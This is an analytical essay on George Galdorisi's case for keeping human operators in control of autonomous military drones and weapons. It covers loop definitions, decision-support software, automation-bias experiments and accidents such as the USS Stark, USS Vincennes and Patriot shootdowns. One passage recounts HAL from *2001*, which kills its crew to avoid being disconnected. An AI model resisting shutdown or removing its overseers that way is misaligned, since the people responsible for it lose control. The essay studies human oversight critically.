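# George Galdorisi on Keeping Humans in Control of Autonomous Military Systems

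## Who Galdorisi is and what he argues

George Galdorisi is a retired US Navy captain who writes about how much autonomy armed forces should give unmanned systems. These are vehicles that operate in the air, on land, and on or under the water with no crew aboard, steered by a remote operator or their own software. Galdorisi wants the US military to have more of them and their software to do more, but only if a person decides whether a weapon fires. He also wants engineers to design the machine around that decision from the start, instead of adding human control to a finished product.

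Galdorisi graduated from the US Naval Academy in 1970 and spent thirty years as a naval aviator, according to the biography in his book with Tangredi, *Algorithms of Armageddon* (2021). He commanded two helicopter squadrons, the amphibious ship USS Cleveland and an amphibious squadron, and ended his naval career as chief of staff of a cruiser-destroyer group. He then joined the Navy's laboratory in San Diego, SPAWAR Systems Center Pacific (later Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific), as director of strategic assessments and technical futures. By 2021 he had published more than four hundred articles and fourteen books, including thrillers in the Tom Clancy's Op-Center series.

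In the 1980s the Office of Naval Research began a program on how people make decisions under stress, and engineers at the San Diego laboratory where Galdorisi works designed prototype displays based on that research. Galdorisi and Tangredi name the laboratory as a leader of the effort to help crews decide "faster, with fewer people and fewer mistakes." So when Galdorisi recommends that an armed drone carry software to support its operator's decision, he is recommending his employer's own line of work. That is no reason to reject the advice, but it explains why he asks how to make the machines acceptable and rarely asks whether the Navy should have them. He also writes as a former commander, and commanders are among the people who would have to answer for what the machine did.

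### Two kinds of loop

Some of the quarrel over military autonomy comes from loose vocabulary, in the view of Galdorisi and Tangredi (Sam Tangredi, also a retired Navy captain, teaches at the Naval War College). They sort machines by what a person can still do once the machine is running:

- With a human *in the loop*, the machine performs a function for a while, then stops and waits for human input before it continues.
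- With a human *on the loop*, the machine performs the whole function by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene if it fails.
- With a human *out of the loop*, the machine performs the whole function and nobody can intervene. Only this arrangement counts as fully autonomous.

Following the defense analyst Paul Scharre, they treat autonomy as a relation between a machine and its controller, separate from the machine's intelligence. A contact mine has no intelligence, yet once a ship has laid it, nobody is in or on the loop. A drone with very good software may still stop and wait for permission. Galdorisi needs this distinction because he wants to make the machine more intelligent without changing the person's role. The definitions become less clear when time is short. A supervisor still counts as on the loop when the machine finishes before anyone can react, even though the supervisor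 has no real chance to intervene.

The other loop in his writing is the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described combat as this repeating cycle, drawing on Korean War dogfights between American F-86 Sabres and Soviet-built MiG-15s. To orient is to work out what the observation means. *Fielding Unmanned Systems Warfighters Can Employ* (2018), by Galdorisi and Volner, quotes an explanation by the F-16's chief designer, Harry Hillaker, that the pilot who gets through the cycle sooner wins because the opponent is still responding to a situation that has already changed. The paper also reports a 2017 speech in which Admiral John Richardson, then the head of the Navy, said that the service had already invested heavily in observing and acting but could not do much about orienting and deciding until big data and machine learning arrived.

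Galdorisi joins the two loops in a question he has repeated since his autumn 2013 Defense Media Network article, *The Dark Side of Unmanned Systems Autonomy*: Americans want machines that can operate inside an enemy's OODA loop, but are they ready for machines that operate inside their own? A machine fast enough to outpace the enemy can outpace its operator too. The question is a good one, but using "loop" in both senses blurs it. Galdorisi describes US policy as keeping humans "in the OODA loop," but a person could be in that loop by observing and orienting while a machine decides, whereas being in the loop in the strict sense requires being able to hold up the action.

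### From crew sizes to design

Galdorisi begins his argument with the number of people needed to operate drones. In *Designing Autonomous Systems for Warfighters* (2016), he gives Air Force estimates of about 168 people on the ground for a Predator, 180 for a Reaper and 300 for a Global Hawk. Analysts must also review what the cameras record. One day of footage from one Predator could keep nineteen of them busy, according to a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who complained that they sat watching "Death TV." Personnel also became more expensive, with military spending on them rising from $74 billion in 2001 to $159 billion in 2012.

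Galdorisi does not break down the crew sizes, which must include many people besides those at the controls. The numbers are also old. The crew sizes and the nineteen analysts appear in his 2013 article for Defense Media Network, and the analyst figure comes from a newspaper report of January 2011, but Galdorisi and Volner were still using all of them in November 2018. In that paper they updated the personnel bill to $153 billion for 2018 but still described the rise as "almost 115 percent," when the rise to the new figure is about 107 percent. The general point still holds that unmanned aircraft need people to run them.

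The armed services respond by asking for more autonomy. The Navy wants one sailor to control several vehicles, whereas one vehicle now takes many operators. Besides lowering costs, the services want vehicles that keep working where human control is limited and in conditions nobody predicted. They also want speed, because a machine that senses a change and adapts on its own will react sooner than one that has to wait for an operator.

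Some of the evidence Galdorisi quotes suggests that autonomy may not reduce staffing. In *Designing Unmanned Systems for Military Use* (2017), he cites the Armed Forces Journal on an "autonomy paradox," in which systems meant to reduce the need for operators require more people to support them. He also quotes a Marine Corps officer who had worked with military robots in Afghanistan. The officer explained that the priority for such systems was to reduce risk, not staff, and that they worked alongside crewed systems, so their staffing was additional. Galdorisi treats the paradox as a reason to pursue greater autonomy, but a skeptic could take it as a reason to expect little reduction in staff. The case for reductions is stronger for analysts than for ground crews, since software that discards hours of empty video removes work, while a more autonomous aircraft still needs maintenance.

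Galdorisi uses HAL, the ship's computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), to illustrate why people fear giving armed machines more autonomy. HAL appears to have reported an antenna fault by mistake. Two astronauts discuss disconnecting HAL and try to conceal the conversation, but HAL reads their lips and decides to kill them so that it can continue following its programmed directives. The astronauts are "on the loop", meaning that they supervise HAL and can intervene, until HAL removes them from that role.

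Galdorisi concedes that few people today expect a real HAL. He wrote in 2017 that whether such films are far-fetched "isn't the point"; what matters is that national and international media are raising ethical concerns about armed unmanned systems. He therefore uses HAL as evidence about the public, not as a forecast about machines. HAL is still a slightly awkward choice, because it stands for a machine that resists its crew, while a more ordinary danger is an obedient weapon that hits the wrong person. Requiring an operator to approve each shot guards against that mistake but would do little to stop a machine like HAL.

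His other evidence for public alarm is similar. It includes a 2013 newspaper column by Bill Keller that imagined a drone firing by itself, warnings about artificial intelligence from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, and Google's decision in 2018 to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program. Galdorisi and Tangredi object that Maven had nothing to do with armed unmanned systems, and they find the withdrawal especially worrying for that reason. Neither the 2016 article nor the 2021 paper cites an opinion survey, although the paper calls the American public "profoundly concerned."

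Galdorisi warned in 2016 that until someone addresses these concerns, the "enormous potential of these technological marvels may never be realized." This is the boldest claim in his argument and the one he discusses most briefly. It might come true if suppliers withdraw, as Google did, but his own figures suggest otherwise. He put the military's unmanned aircraft at more than 5,000 in the 2013 article for Defense Media Network and at more than 10,000 in 2016, and he says public scrutiny of drones was growing during those years. Remote operators flew most of those aircraft, so the increase doesn't show how the public would react to an autonomous weapon. Still, unease about drones evidently did not keep the military from buying them.

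His remedy is to decide how much autonomy a machine will have while it is still being designed, rather than add control afterward. He wants neither too much autonomy nor too little, but an amount that is "just right," like Goldilocks's porridge. This means focusing less on speed and endurance and more on software, which he thought manufacturers neglected at their trade shows. In the 2013 article, he said companies should put command and communications first, work out how forces will use each vehicle while they develop it, and enable the machine to refuse or abandon a mission. They should also give it decision-support software like that already used in military command centers. Before a weapon fires, the machine presents the operator with the pros and cons, "and there must be an operator in the loop" to weigh them.

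Galdorisi and Tangredi add a reason this is hard, from a 2012 report by the Naval Research Advisory Committee. The people who build and use an unmanned system want different things from it. Its user wants to hand it a task and trust it without constant attention. A roboticist wants a practical machine that does the right thing at the right time, a machine-learning specialist wants it to interpret its sensors, and a cognitive scientist wants it to reason. Someone has to reconcile these aims, and the porridge comparison does not help much because it gives no test for "just right." Galdorisi sets a fixed rule only for the firing of a weapon and leaves the proper degree of autonomy for everything else to the designers.

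### Moral duty and public acceptance

Galdorisi has two reasons for keeping the operator, and he tends not to separate them clearly. The moral one is that a human should make the decision to kill. He repeatedly quotes Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, who said in 2015 that "humans should be the only ones to decide when to use lethal force." This reason rests on the idea that a commander who delegates a decision to a machine is still to blame for the result. Operators of highly autonomous systems often wonder what the machine is doing, why, and what it will do next. In 2017 Galdorisi concluded that an operator in that position could hardly be effective. By 2021 he and Tangredi had drawn a stronger conclusion from the same questions, that such an operator could hardly fulfill his or her responsibility for what the system does.

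The argument depends more on the practical reason, public acceptance, than on the moral one. Its reasoning from crew sizes to design would still hold without the moral premise, because the services want autonomy and the public fears it, so engineers had better build in a human role that the public can see. The moral premise alone would leave a principle about responsibility, unconnected to the cost of crews or to the warning that the systems may never reach their potential. Galdorisi also defends the moral premise less. He puts the demand for an operator in the loop between dashes in the middle of a sentence about something else, as if every reader already agreed.

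This makes his conclusion more vulnerable than his tone suggests, because public opinion can change. If voters grew used to autonomous weapons, or if a war made them impatient with restraint, the practical reason for keeping a human operator would no longer hold, and only the argument about responsibility would remain. Public acceptance also depends on what people believe about control, and a good publicity campaign could change that belief without any change to the weapons. Galdorisi's case would be stronger if he had based it on responsibility and used public opinion only as additional support.

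### The argument from 2013 to 2021

The 2013 article already had nearly all the elements of his argument: the crew figures, the OODA loop, HAL and the operator in the loop. In February 2015 Galdorisi and Rachel Volner, who also worked at the laboratory, published "Keeping Humans in the Loop" in Proceedings, the magazine of the US Naval Institute. His August 2016 article in Small Wars Journal, an online military periodical, cites it for the crew figures. That October he presented the argument at a conference in Canada, where his slides for *The Rise of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) went from "Challenges" to "The Dark Side" to "Designing in the Right Degree of Autonomy." The title of his second Small Wars Journal article, published in August 2017, includes "augmented intelligence," his term for software that presents options to a human, who then decides.

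A footnote in Galdorisi and Tangredi lists his earlier writing on the subject, including three more articles in Proceedings, "Producing Unmanned Systems Even Lawyers Can Love" (June 2018), "The Navy Knows It Needs AI, It Just Isn't Certain Why" (May 2019) and "Warfighting Demands Better Decisions. Who Will Make Them: A Man or a Machine?" (June 2020). The titles shift from vehicles toward decisions. In the 2021 paper, Galdorisi and Tangredi expect artificial intelligence to matter even more for human decision-making than for drones. They support their case with rival militaries and past accidents instead of the crew figures and staffing costs used earlier. Two months before the paper, they published an edited book on naval uses of the technology, *AI at War* (2021), with Work among the contributors.

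Galdorisi's formula for weapons did not change through these years. The words "there must be an operator in the loop" appear in 2013, 2016, 2017 and 2021, and the 2021 paper extends the promise beyond weapons, stating that military operators "will always be in-the-loop." But the 2016 and 2017 articles also contain a looser formula, that a system must always have "the option for human control and verification." Under the 2021 definitions, a person with the option to take control is *on* the loop. The two formulas have the same effect when there is time to consult an operator, but they differ when a missile is already on its way. Work, in his remark about lethal force, went on to say that under attack at machine speed "we want to have a machine that can protect us." Tangredi has since explained why unmanned systems in wartime will need to make lethal decisions without direct human input, according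 to Defense Daily's *Navy AI Expert*.

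## What he wants the machine to do: a patrol drone, an armed drone and a car

The software that Galdorisi calls augmented intelligence has to sort what a machine's sensors collect before it can offer the operator options. In *View from the Labs* (2020), a column for naval helicopter crews, he advises the military to worry less about what general artificial intelligence may do in several decades and more about what "narrow" software, built for one defined task, can do now. He explains the idea with a patrol drone that a person supervises, an armed drone for which a person makes the decision, and a car, which he offers as evidence that users want such an arrangement.

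### A patrol over the Pacific

The MQ-4C Triton is a Navy surveillance drone that can stay in the air for thirty hours. Its operator watches the video as it arrives, and most of it shows empty sea. Galdorisi imagines a flight from San Francisco to Tokyo, a little over 5,000 miles, which takes about fifteen hours. He improves it in stages:

1. The drone sends all its video, and the operator watches fifteen hours of mostly empty ocean.
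2. Software detects ships, and the drone sends only the video of those.
3. Software checks each ship for three signs of ordinary traffic. The ship should be in a known shipping lane, have filed a voyage plan with the maritime authorities, and be transmitting on the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the radio signal by which ships report who and where they are. A ship that passes gets a flag saying that it deserves only a glance. One that fails, for example by turning sharply out of the lane, triggers an immediate alert.
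4. Eventually, software classifies what it detects, which could lead to automatic target recognition even in bad weather.

Galdorisi and Tangredi also let the drone choose how to report. Before launch, the commander sets the acceptable risk of an enemy intercepting the signal. The drone then picks the safest radio path. If every path is too risky, it flies back until it can use line-of-sight radio, or launches a smaller drone to carry the data home.

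Galdorisi is content with a human on the loop here because he considers a patrol one of the "more benign situations." The filter saves labor, and few people can watch empty water attentively for hours. But its designers have already chosen what counts as a ship and how certain the software must be before it sends a picture. If the software isn't certain enough about a small wooden boat, the operator never sees the video. The three checks also test only whether a ship looks ordinary, so a crew with something to hide can pass them by staying in the lane, filing a plan and transmitting a false identity. An honest fishing boat with no transmitter sets off an alert.

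The operator will notice a needless alert, but a ship the filter misses never appears on the screen, so a person on the loop can't intervene. The Navy could reduce the problem by keeping the full video and having operators review random samples of what the filter discarded or marked as ordinary. Galdorisi doesn't propose such a check.

The patrol can also inform a decision to fight. In the 2020 and 2021 versions of the example, the Triton reports to a commander at sea who must decide whether to go forward, wait or retreat. If the commander chooses to force an engagement, the software presents options with the pros and cons of each. Galdorisi insists that the software "should not" make the decision. But if the filter missed a ship, none of the options will account for it, so an error in the supervised patrol can affect the decision he reserves for a human.

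### Watching a suspect

In the second example, operators have flown a series of drone missions over a terrorist and are waiting for a superior to authorize a missile strike. Galdorisi says the bar is higher here for what the operator must know. The software should anticipate the superior's questions and answer each with at least "a percentage probability or confidence level." His list of questions gives some content to the "pros and cons" matrix that he wants the operator to see before any weapon fires:

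- **Identity:** How confident is the system that this is the intended target, and on what basis? The basis could be face recognition, voice recognition, a pattern of behavior, association with certain people, or the presence of known relatives or associates nearby.
- **Harm to others:** What is the risk to family members, known associates and unknown people?
- **Timing:** What might happen if the operators wait instead of striking now?

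He calls these only a subset of the questions. This is the decision for which he insists on an operator in the loop.

The matrix is a sensible start, and a superior who had to read it would at least see the bystanders listed. But some of its entries conflict. The presence of relatives raises both confidence that the man is the target and the number of innocent people the missile could kill. The matrix also has no entry for who else the man might be.

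Galdorisi also treats a probability and a confidence level as interchangeable, which can be a lethal mistake. Suppose, *with invented numbers*, that a drone observes 1,000 men, one of whom is the target. Its face-recognition software is right 90 percent of the time, so it has a 90 percent chance of matching the target and a 10 percent chance of wrongly matching any other man. It will flag about 100 of the 999 others. The chance that a flagged man is the target is therefore

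0.9 / (0.9 + 99.9) ≈ 0.9 percent,

although the operator's screen may show "90%."

More evidence helps if it is independent. Under the same assumptions, a voice match of equal accuracy raises the chance to about 7.5 percent. Adding matches on behavior and associates raises it to about 87 percent. But the items on Galdorisi's list overlap. The target's brother may look and sound like him, visit the same relatives and meet the same friends, so he could match on all of them.

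A 90 percent match does mean a 90 percent chance that the man is the target if earlier intelligence had already put the chance at 50 percent. That may usually be so after weeks of surveillance, and Galdorisi writes as if it were, since he calls the man a terrorist before asking whether he is the right person. The display would still have to show how likely the man was to be the target before the match, because a score that can justify a strike in one case can be almost worthless in another.

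He adds that such software would relieve operators of the need to make snap decisions during combat, which is in tension with his rule. The software can save the operator from having to assemble facts in a hurry, but if it also makes the decision, the operator is no longer in the loop in any useful sense.

### What drivers want

Galdorisi sorts cars into fully manual ones ("something your parents drove"), driverless ones, and ones with augmented intelligence, which assist a driver who stays in charge. By 2017, he wrote, carmakers had become less eager for full autonomy, and more consumers wanted to be in the loop. He infers from this that warfighters want augmented intelligence in their machines too.

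He quotes at length a survey, described in a 2016 *New York Times* article, in which Azim Shariff, Iyad Rahwan and Jean-François Bonnefon asked people whom a driverless car should protect. Most respondents thought it more ethical for the car to minimize total casualties, even at its passengers' expense, but they would refuse to buy such a car and preferred one that protected its passengers. Both cars drive themselves, so the choice doesn't show whether people want to be in control. If the survey has a lesson for the military, it is that users may prefer a machine that shifts danger from themselves to bystanders, which is a reason not to let their preferences determine the design.

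Even if a survey found that drivers insist on keeping control of their cars, it would be weak evidence about soldiers, who don't buy their own equipment and who face an enemy trying to deceive their sensors. It also wouldn't show that cars are safer with a driver in charge, which would take crash records. Galdorisi concedes that the comparison is "not a perfect one-to-one match" and that drivers may change their minds. Since he wrote, driverless taxis have begun carrying paying passengers at commercial scale in American cities. This doesn't refute a claim about drivers, because taxi passengers never expected to steer. But it does show that many people will accept a machine in full control of a dangerous task if the service is useful to them, contrary to what Galdorisi assumes in his argument from public acceptance.

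### Deferring to the machine

Near the end of the 2018 paper, Galdorisi and Volner offer a better comparison from driving. They quote a book by Hubert Dreyfus and Sean Dorrance Kelly, who complain that a driver using GPS ends up following its directions exactly. A navigation device is augmented intelligence in Galdorisi's sense, since it gathers information, proposes a route and leaves the decision to the driver, but the driver usually takes the proposed route. Galdorisi and Volner conclude that an operator "must not be tempted to cede complete authority to the machine," but they say little about how to prevent this.

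Psychologists call this tendency automation bias, which means relying on an automated aid more than its reliability warrants. It is the main objection to Galdorisi's proposal, because an operator who approves whatever the software recommends still counts as in the loop but adds nothing to the decision.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how much people defer to such advice in a military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant completed ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds the participant then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether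 the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still undergoing testing.

Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds where they could. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated chance of a change was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. People who had identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answers on the algorithm's advice about 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who had identified none. Changes also rose by about three percentage points in the harder rounds, but those rounds differed in both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was visible, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of time pressure. Changing an answer was not always a mistake,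 because half of the advice was correct.

The follow-up study measured mistakes directly, in people more like those Galdorisi has in mind. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer from the algorithm in 3.9 percent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 percent. Among trials with wrong advice, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores, the rates were 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the comparison group.

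The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice from the algorithm in about 45 percent of trials, which would make undue distrust far more common than undue trust. That figure is probably inflated. Only half of the advice was correct, so 45 percent of all trials would mean that people rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations. Based on the trial counts, the figure seems to include trials in which participants' first answer already agreed with the algorithm, so they had no reason to change it.

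Defenders of augmented intelligence can reply that training reduces automation bias, and Kahn and colleagues lean toward this explanation. West Point teaches cadets about both AI and military decisions. The cadets showed the kind of judgment an operator needs, switching nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still undergoing testing, while the comparison group barely distinguished between them. Still, the study didn't isolate the effect of training. West Point selects its students, fewer than half of the cadets invited took part, and AI tools became much more familiar in the three years between the two surveys. Being a cadet predicted fewer errors, but a participant's measured background in AI did not.

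Interface design can also help. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that the most effective designs prompt users to verify the software's output independently. In the strike example, the operator could record a judgment about the man's identity before seeing the software's score, as participants in both experiments did with the aircraft. The matrix could also begin with the strongest evidence that he is someone else.

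These remedies fit the armed drone better than the patrol drone. Both experiments tested whether people follow wrong advice, but a Triton operator would miss a ship by failing to act because the system raised no alert, which neither experiment tested. Greater accuracy may make this problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. After months of reliable filtering, the operator may therefore be less watchful when the filter fails.

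The US military already uses software of roughly the kind Galdorisi describes. The Maven Smart System combines image analysis with other data to identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that it let twenty people in an Army corps match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the Iraq War. In the 2026 war against Iran, it helped US forces attack thousands of targets in a short time. Commanders still made the decisions, but a staff of twenty has far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

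### Knowing what the machine is doing

Galdorisi recognizes that operators can't oversee a machine whose behavior they don't understand. In 2018, he and Volner argued that an operator should never have to ask the familiar questions of what the machine is doing and why, so every unmanned system must be designed with explainability "as a first-order criterion."

They don't specify what would count as an explanation. The strike matrix partly explains a match by showing the operator that it rests on, say, a face and a voice, but it doesn't show how the software weighed them or why it matched this face to the target's. According to Kahn and colleagues, explanations that are simplistic or mentally demanding can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. A more practical test would be whether operators using a particular display can tell good recommendations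 from bad ones. The Navy could measure that before fielding the system, with an experiment much like the aircraft task.

To convey how much software the right balance might require, Galdorisi and Volner write that the F-35 fighter has "ten billion lines of computer code" even with a pilot to supervise it. An article on Defense Media Network gives the same figure in almost the same words. The figure is far too high. Michael Sullivan of the Government Accountability Office testified that the aircraft required an estimated 24 million lines, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Gizmodo, drawing on the same office's work, reported nearly 10 million lines on board, so someone may have written "billion" for "million." The length of the code is also a poor guide to autonomy, since a contact mine works on its own without any code.

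## Accidents, combat speed and rival militaries

Galdorisi's best evidence that commanders need more help from machines is a list of accidents. He and Tangredi argue that in each, the necessary data existed, but nobody sorted and displayed it in time for the decision-maker. They don't blame the crews, who in their view did their best with the tools they had.

Three of the cases bear most directly on who should control a weapon: the attack on the frigate USS Stark, the downing of an Iranian airliner by the cruiser USS Vincennes, and two mistaken shootdowns by Patriot air-defense batteries. The others are the 1994 shootdown of two US Army helicopters by Air Force fighters over Iraq (26 killed), a submarine's 2001 collision with a Japanese fishing vessel as it surfaced beneath it (nine killed), two collisions between destroyers and merchant ships in 2017 (17 killed), and Iran's shootdown of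 a Ukrainian airliner in 2020 (176 killed).

### USS Stark

On the evening of May 17, 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi Mirage fighter hit the USS Stark with two Exocet anti-ship missiles in international waters in the Persian Gulf. The attack killed 37 sailors and wounded 21, according to *Remembering the attack on the USS Stark* (Crane, 2019).

Galdorisi and Tangredi write that the captain wrongly assumed neither side would target an American warship, so he was not alarmed at first when his ship tried to contact an approaching aircraft. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the official investigation, gave a different account in his 1987 report, which the U.S. Navy (2018) made available under the Freedom of Information Act. He found that the captain knew an Iraqi jet was flying a ship-attack profile and had told the officer in charge of the combat information center to watch it closely.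 But the captain went to his cabin before the Stark's own radar detected the jet, and nobody told him when it did. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* ranks Sharp's inquiry above a parallel one by a House committee because Sharp's team cross-examined all the participants, while the committee interviewed only enlisted personnel.

The crew had more than an hour's notice of the jet, since a radar plane was tracking it and another ship was relaying its position. The last minutes went as follows, in approximate local time:

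- **9:01 p.m.** The Stark's radar detected the jet, and an operator began tracking it continuously.
- **9:02** An operator told the officer in charge that the jet would pass within four nautical miles.
- **9:03** With the jet 43 miles away, the operator asked permission to send a standard radio warning. The officer replied, "No, wait."
- **9:05** The jet turned toward the ship at a range of 32.5 miles. Nobody in the room noticed.
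- **9:07** The pilot fired the first missile. The officer now saw that the jet had turned, sent for the captain and ordered warnings.
- **9:08** The first warning went out, and the pilot fired again.
- **9:09** Both missiles hit, less than a minute apart.

The sensors had supplied the important facts. An Exocet has a nominal range of 38 nautical miles, so the jet was already close enough to fire when it turned. An alarm triggered by that turn would have given the crew about two minutes before the first launch and about four before the first hit. It would have needed only the jet's range and bearing, which the radar was already measuring, so it would not have required artificial intelligence. If it had also sounded in the captain's cabin, he could have acted without waiting for his officer.

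Still, the officer thought the jet was unlikely to attack, and he could have dismissed an alarm as he dismissed the request to send a warning. Software would not have filled the empty posts either. The technician who operated the close-in gun had gone to the toilet. Nobody was on duty at the weapons control officer's console, and the officer who hurried over to it had to ask the ship's second-in-command, who had come in on administrative business, to get out of the chair.

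The close-in gun can fire at incoming missiles automatically, but it stayed on standby throughout the attack. It might have failed anyway, because it had a wiring fault and the crew had not fired it since March. Even so, the attack on the Stark supports letting a machine act in the last seconds at least as strongly as it supports giving people better displays.

### USS Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Galdorisi and Tangredi write that the captain mistakenly believed the aircraft was closing and descending. It was closing but climbing. They also write that he fired one missile, but he fired two, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal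 Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

Aegis, the ship's radar and combat system, correctly tracked the flight climbing steadily inside a 20-mile-wide civilian airway and transmitting an ordinary civilian code. The F-14 label came from a separate device that reads aircraft identification signals. An operator had selected the airliner as it took off, but the device kept reading signals from near the airport unless he moved its range setting by hand, which he didn't do for almost 90 seconds. It picked up a code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s, possibly from a military aircraft on the ground. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that a sailor also checked the airline schedule but missed the flight, partly because the room was dark, the schedule involved a time difference and the plane was late.

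After that, the crew's expectations caused much of the error. In the last minute or so, a petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, although his own screen showed it climbing. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment," in which a person under stress unconsciously fits the evidence to what he expects. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed on the reports without checking the readout in front of him. The captain trusted his adviser and was watching the gunboats on a large display that could not show altitude. He had planned to fire at 20 miles but waited until the aircraft was about nine miles away, less than four minutes after he first heard of it.

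Of the three cases, this one gives Galdorisi the most support. U.S. Department of Defense investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on his combat system alone. They recommended an option to show altitude on the large display and a way to make the identification device follow the selected aircraft automatically. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted the displays to separate crucial information from the rest. Galdorisi and Tangredi were still asking for much the same thing in 2021, though the most useful improvement in 1988 might have been an arrow showing that the aircraft was climbing.

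The commanders who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the final report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it because the aircraft was still low enough to attack, was flying straight at the ship from a military airfield, and had not answered repeated warnings. A decision aid that scored aircraft on those signs might also have rated the airliner hostile.

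Galdorisi claims that a commander can't escape responsibility by delegating a decision. In this case, the chief investigator recommended no discipline for anyone. Crist issued a letter of censure to the air-warfare adviser, but the secretary of defense had it withdrawn after Crowe objected. Crowe believed that the crew had acted reasonably under extreme pressure, and he may have been right. Even so, keeping a human in the loop only identifies who made the decision and doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer for it.

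### The Patriot batteries

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 within a week and a half, killing three aviators. According to Galdorisi and Tangredi, the crews were operating the batteries in automated mode, and nobody stopped the system when it treated friendly aircraft as enemies. They write that investigators determined a human on the loop should have been overseeing the batteries.

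Galdorisi and Tangredi give the case only two sentences and don't explain what the system took the aircraft for, how long the crews had, or whether an operator approved either launch. The last question matters most for their argument. If operators approved the launches, they were in the loop and accepted a false identification, which would be automation bias. If the batteries fired unless someone intervened, the operators were at most on the loop, and supervision failed.

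A decision aid would have helped only if it had information that the battery lacked. A Patriot battery already sorts radar tracks and shows its crew which ones look hostile, so an aid that repeated the battery's identification would have made the crew more confident in the mistake. The crews needed an independent check, such as the planned routes of friendly aircraft or a track from another radar, and enough time to use it.

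### What human error proves

People made the decisions on the Stark and the Vincennes, and they got them wrong. Those cases support giving people better information, but not human control itself. A skeptic could use the Vincennes against Galdorisi, because the combat system's picture was more accurate than the crew's. Galdorisi could reply that tracking an aircraft accurately is not the same as making a judgment about it. As Crowe pointed out, nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. That reply is fair for the technology of 1988, but it weakens as software improves at identifying aircraft. He would then have to rely on his moral premise that a human should make the decision to kill.

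Only the Patriot case counts in favor of human control, and its lesson is about the quality of supervision. A soldier sitting beside an automated battery is "on the loop" by definition, but may not have the time or the evidence to overrule it.

The list also includes only failures. Investigators who know how an event ended can nearly always find the data that should have settled the crew's decision, but the crew had to pick it out from everything else on their screens. To estimate how many accidents a decision aid would prevent, the Navy would need to know how often crews with similar data decided correctly and how often crews make new mistakes because an aid is wrong.

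### Attacks at machine speed

Galdorisi and Tangredi blame the accidents on speed. They write that captains of sailing frigates often had hours or days to make a critical choice, while today's captains have minutes or seconds. The Stark only partly fits this explanation, since its crew had more than an hour to prepare and ran out of time only at the end. Better information can help someone who has minutes but is of little use to someone who has seconds. Galdorisi relies on Robert Work for the latter case.

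Work said in 2015 that only humans should decide to use lethal force, but that forces under attack, "especially at machine speeds," want a machine that can protect them. In the same speech he named cyberattacks, electronic warfare and large missile raids as areas where human reactions are too slow. Galdorisi and Tangredi take him to mean that machines should "collaborate with operators" in defense. This understates the difficulty, because a weapon that has to fire within seconds leaves no time to present the pros and cons to an operator and wait for an answer. Under their own definitions, its operator is on the loop at best, so the machine defense Work describes is an exception to their rule that an operator must be in the loop.

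The exception is easy to justify when the target is a missile. If the Stark's gun had shot down the two Exocets by itself, it would have killed nobody, and the captain would still have decided to switch it to automatic. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also treats some defensive systems separately. But this justification depends on the machine being able to distinguish a missile from an aircraft with people inside, which Patriot missile-defense batteries failed to do when they killed three aviators.

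Work's wording also leaves room to broaden the exception. He says "especially" at machine speeds, not "only," so any attack might qualify. The captain of the Vincennes believed that the aircraft approaching at five or six miles a minute, Iran Air 655, was about to attack. The exception would cover shooting it down if it applied to aircraft that *may* be about to attack.

It could also extend to land. Crowe sent an Aegis cruiser to the Gulf mainly because of Iran's Silkworm missile, which a shore battery could launch on a few minutes' notice and which would reach its target within seconds. A commander facing such a weapon has good reason to destroy the launcher before it fires, and perhaps to let a machine do so as soon as it detects the launcher. A self-defense rule would then permit a machine to choose targets on enemy territory and kill the people operating them.

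A narrower exception would let a machine fire by itself only at uncrewed weapons already heading for the people it protects, and only for a period a commander has set. Galdorisi doesn't propose this or any other limit. He also wants US forces to act faster than their enemies on offense, so the argument from speed could apply there too.

### Russia, China and *Algorithms of Armageddon*

The speed of combat depends partly on what the other side builds. Galdorisi and Tangredi worry that rivals will overtake the United States in military AI, but they suggest that an even greater concern may be that authoritarian governments, especially Russia's, are less committed to keeping a human in the loop.

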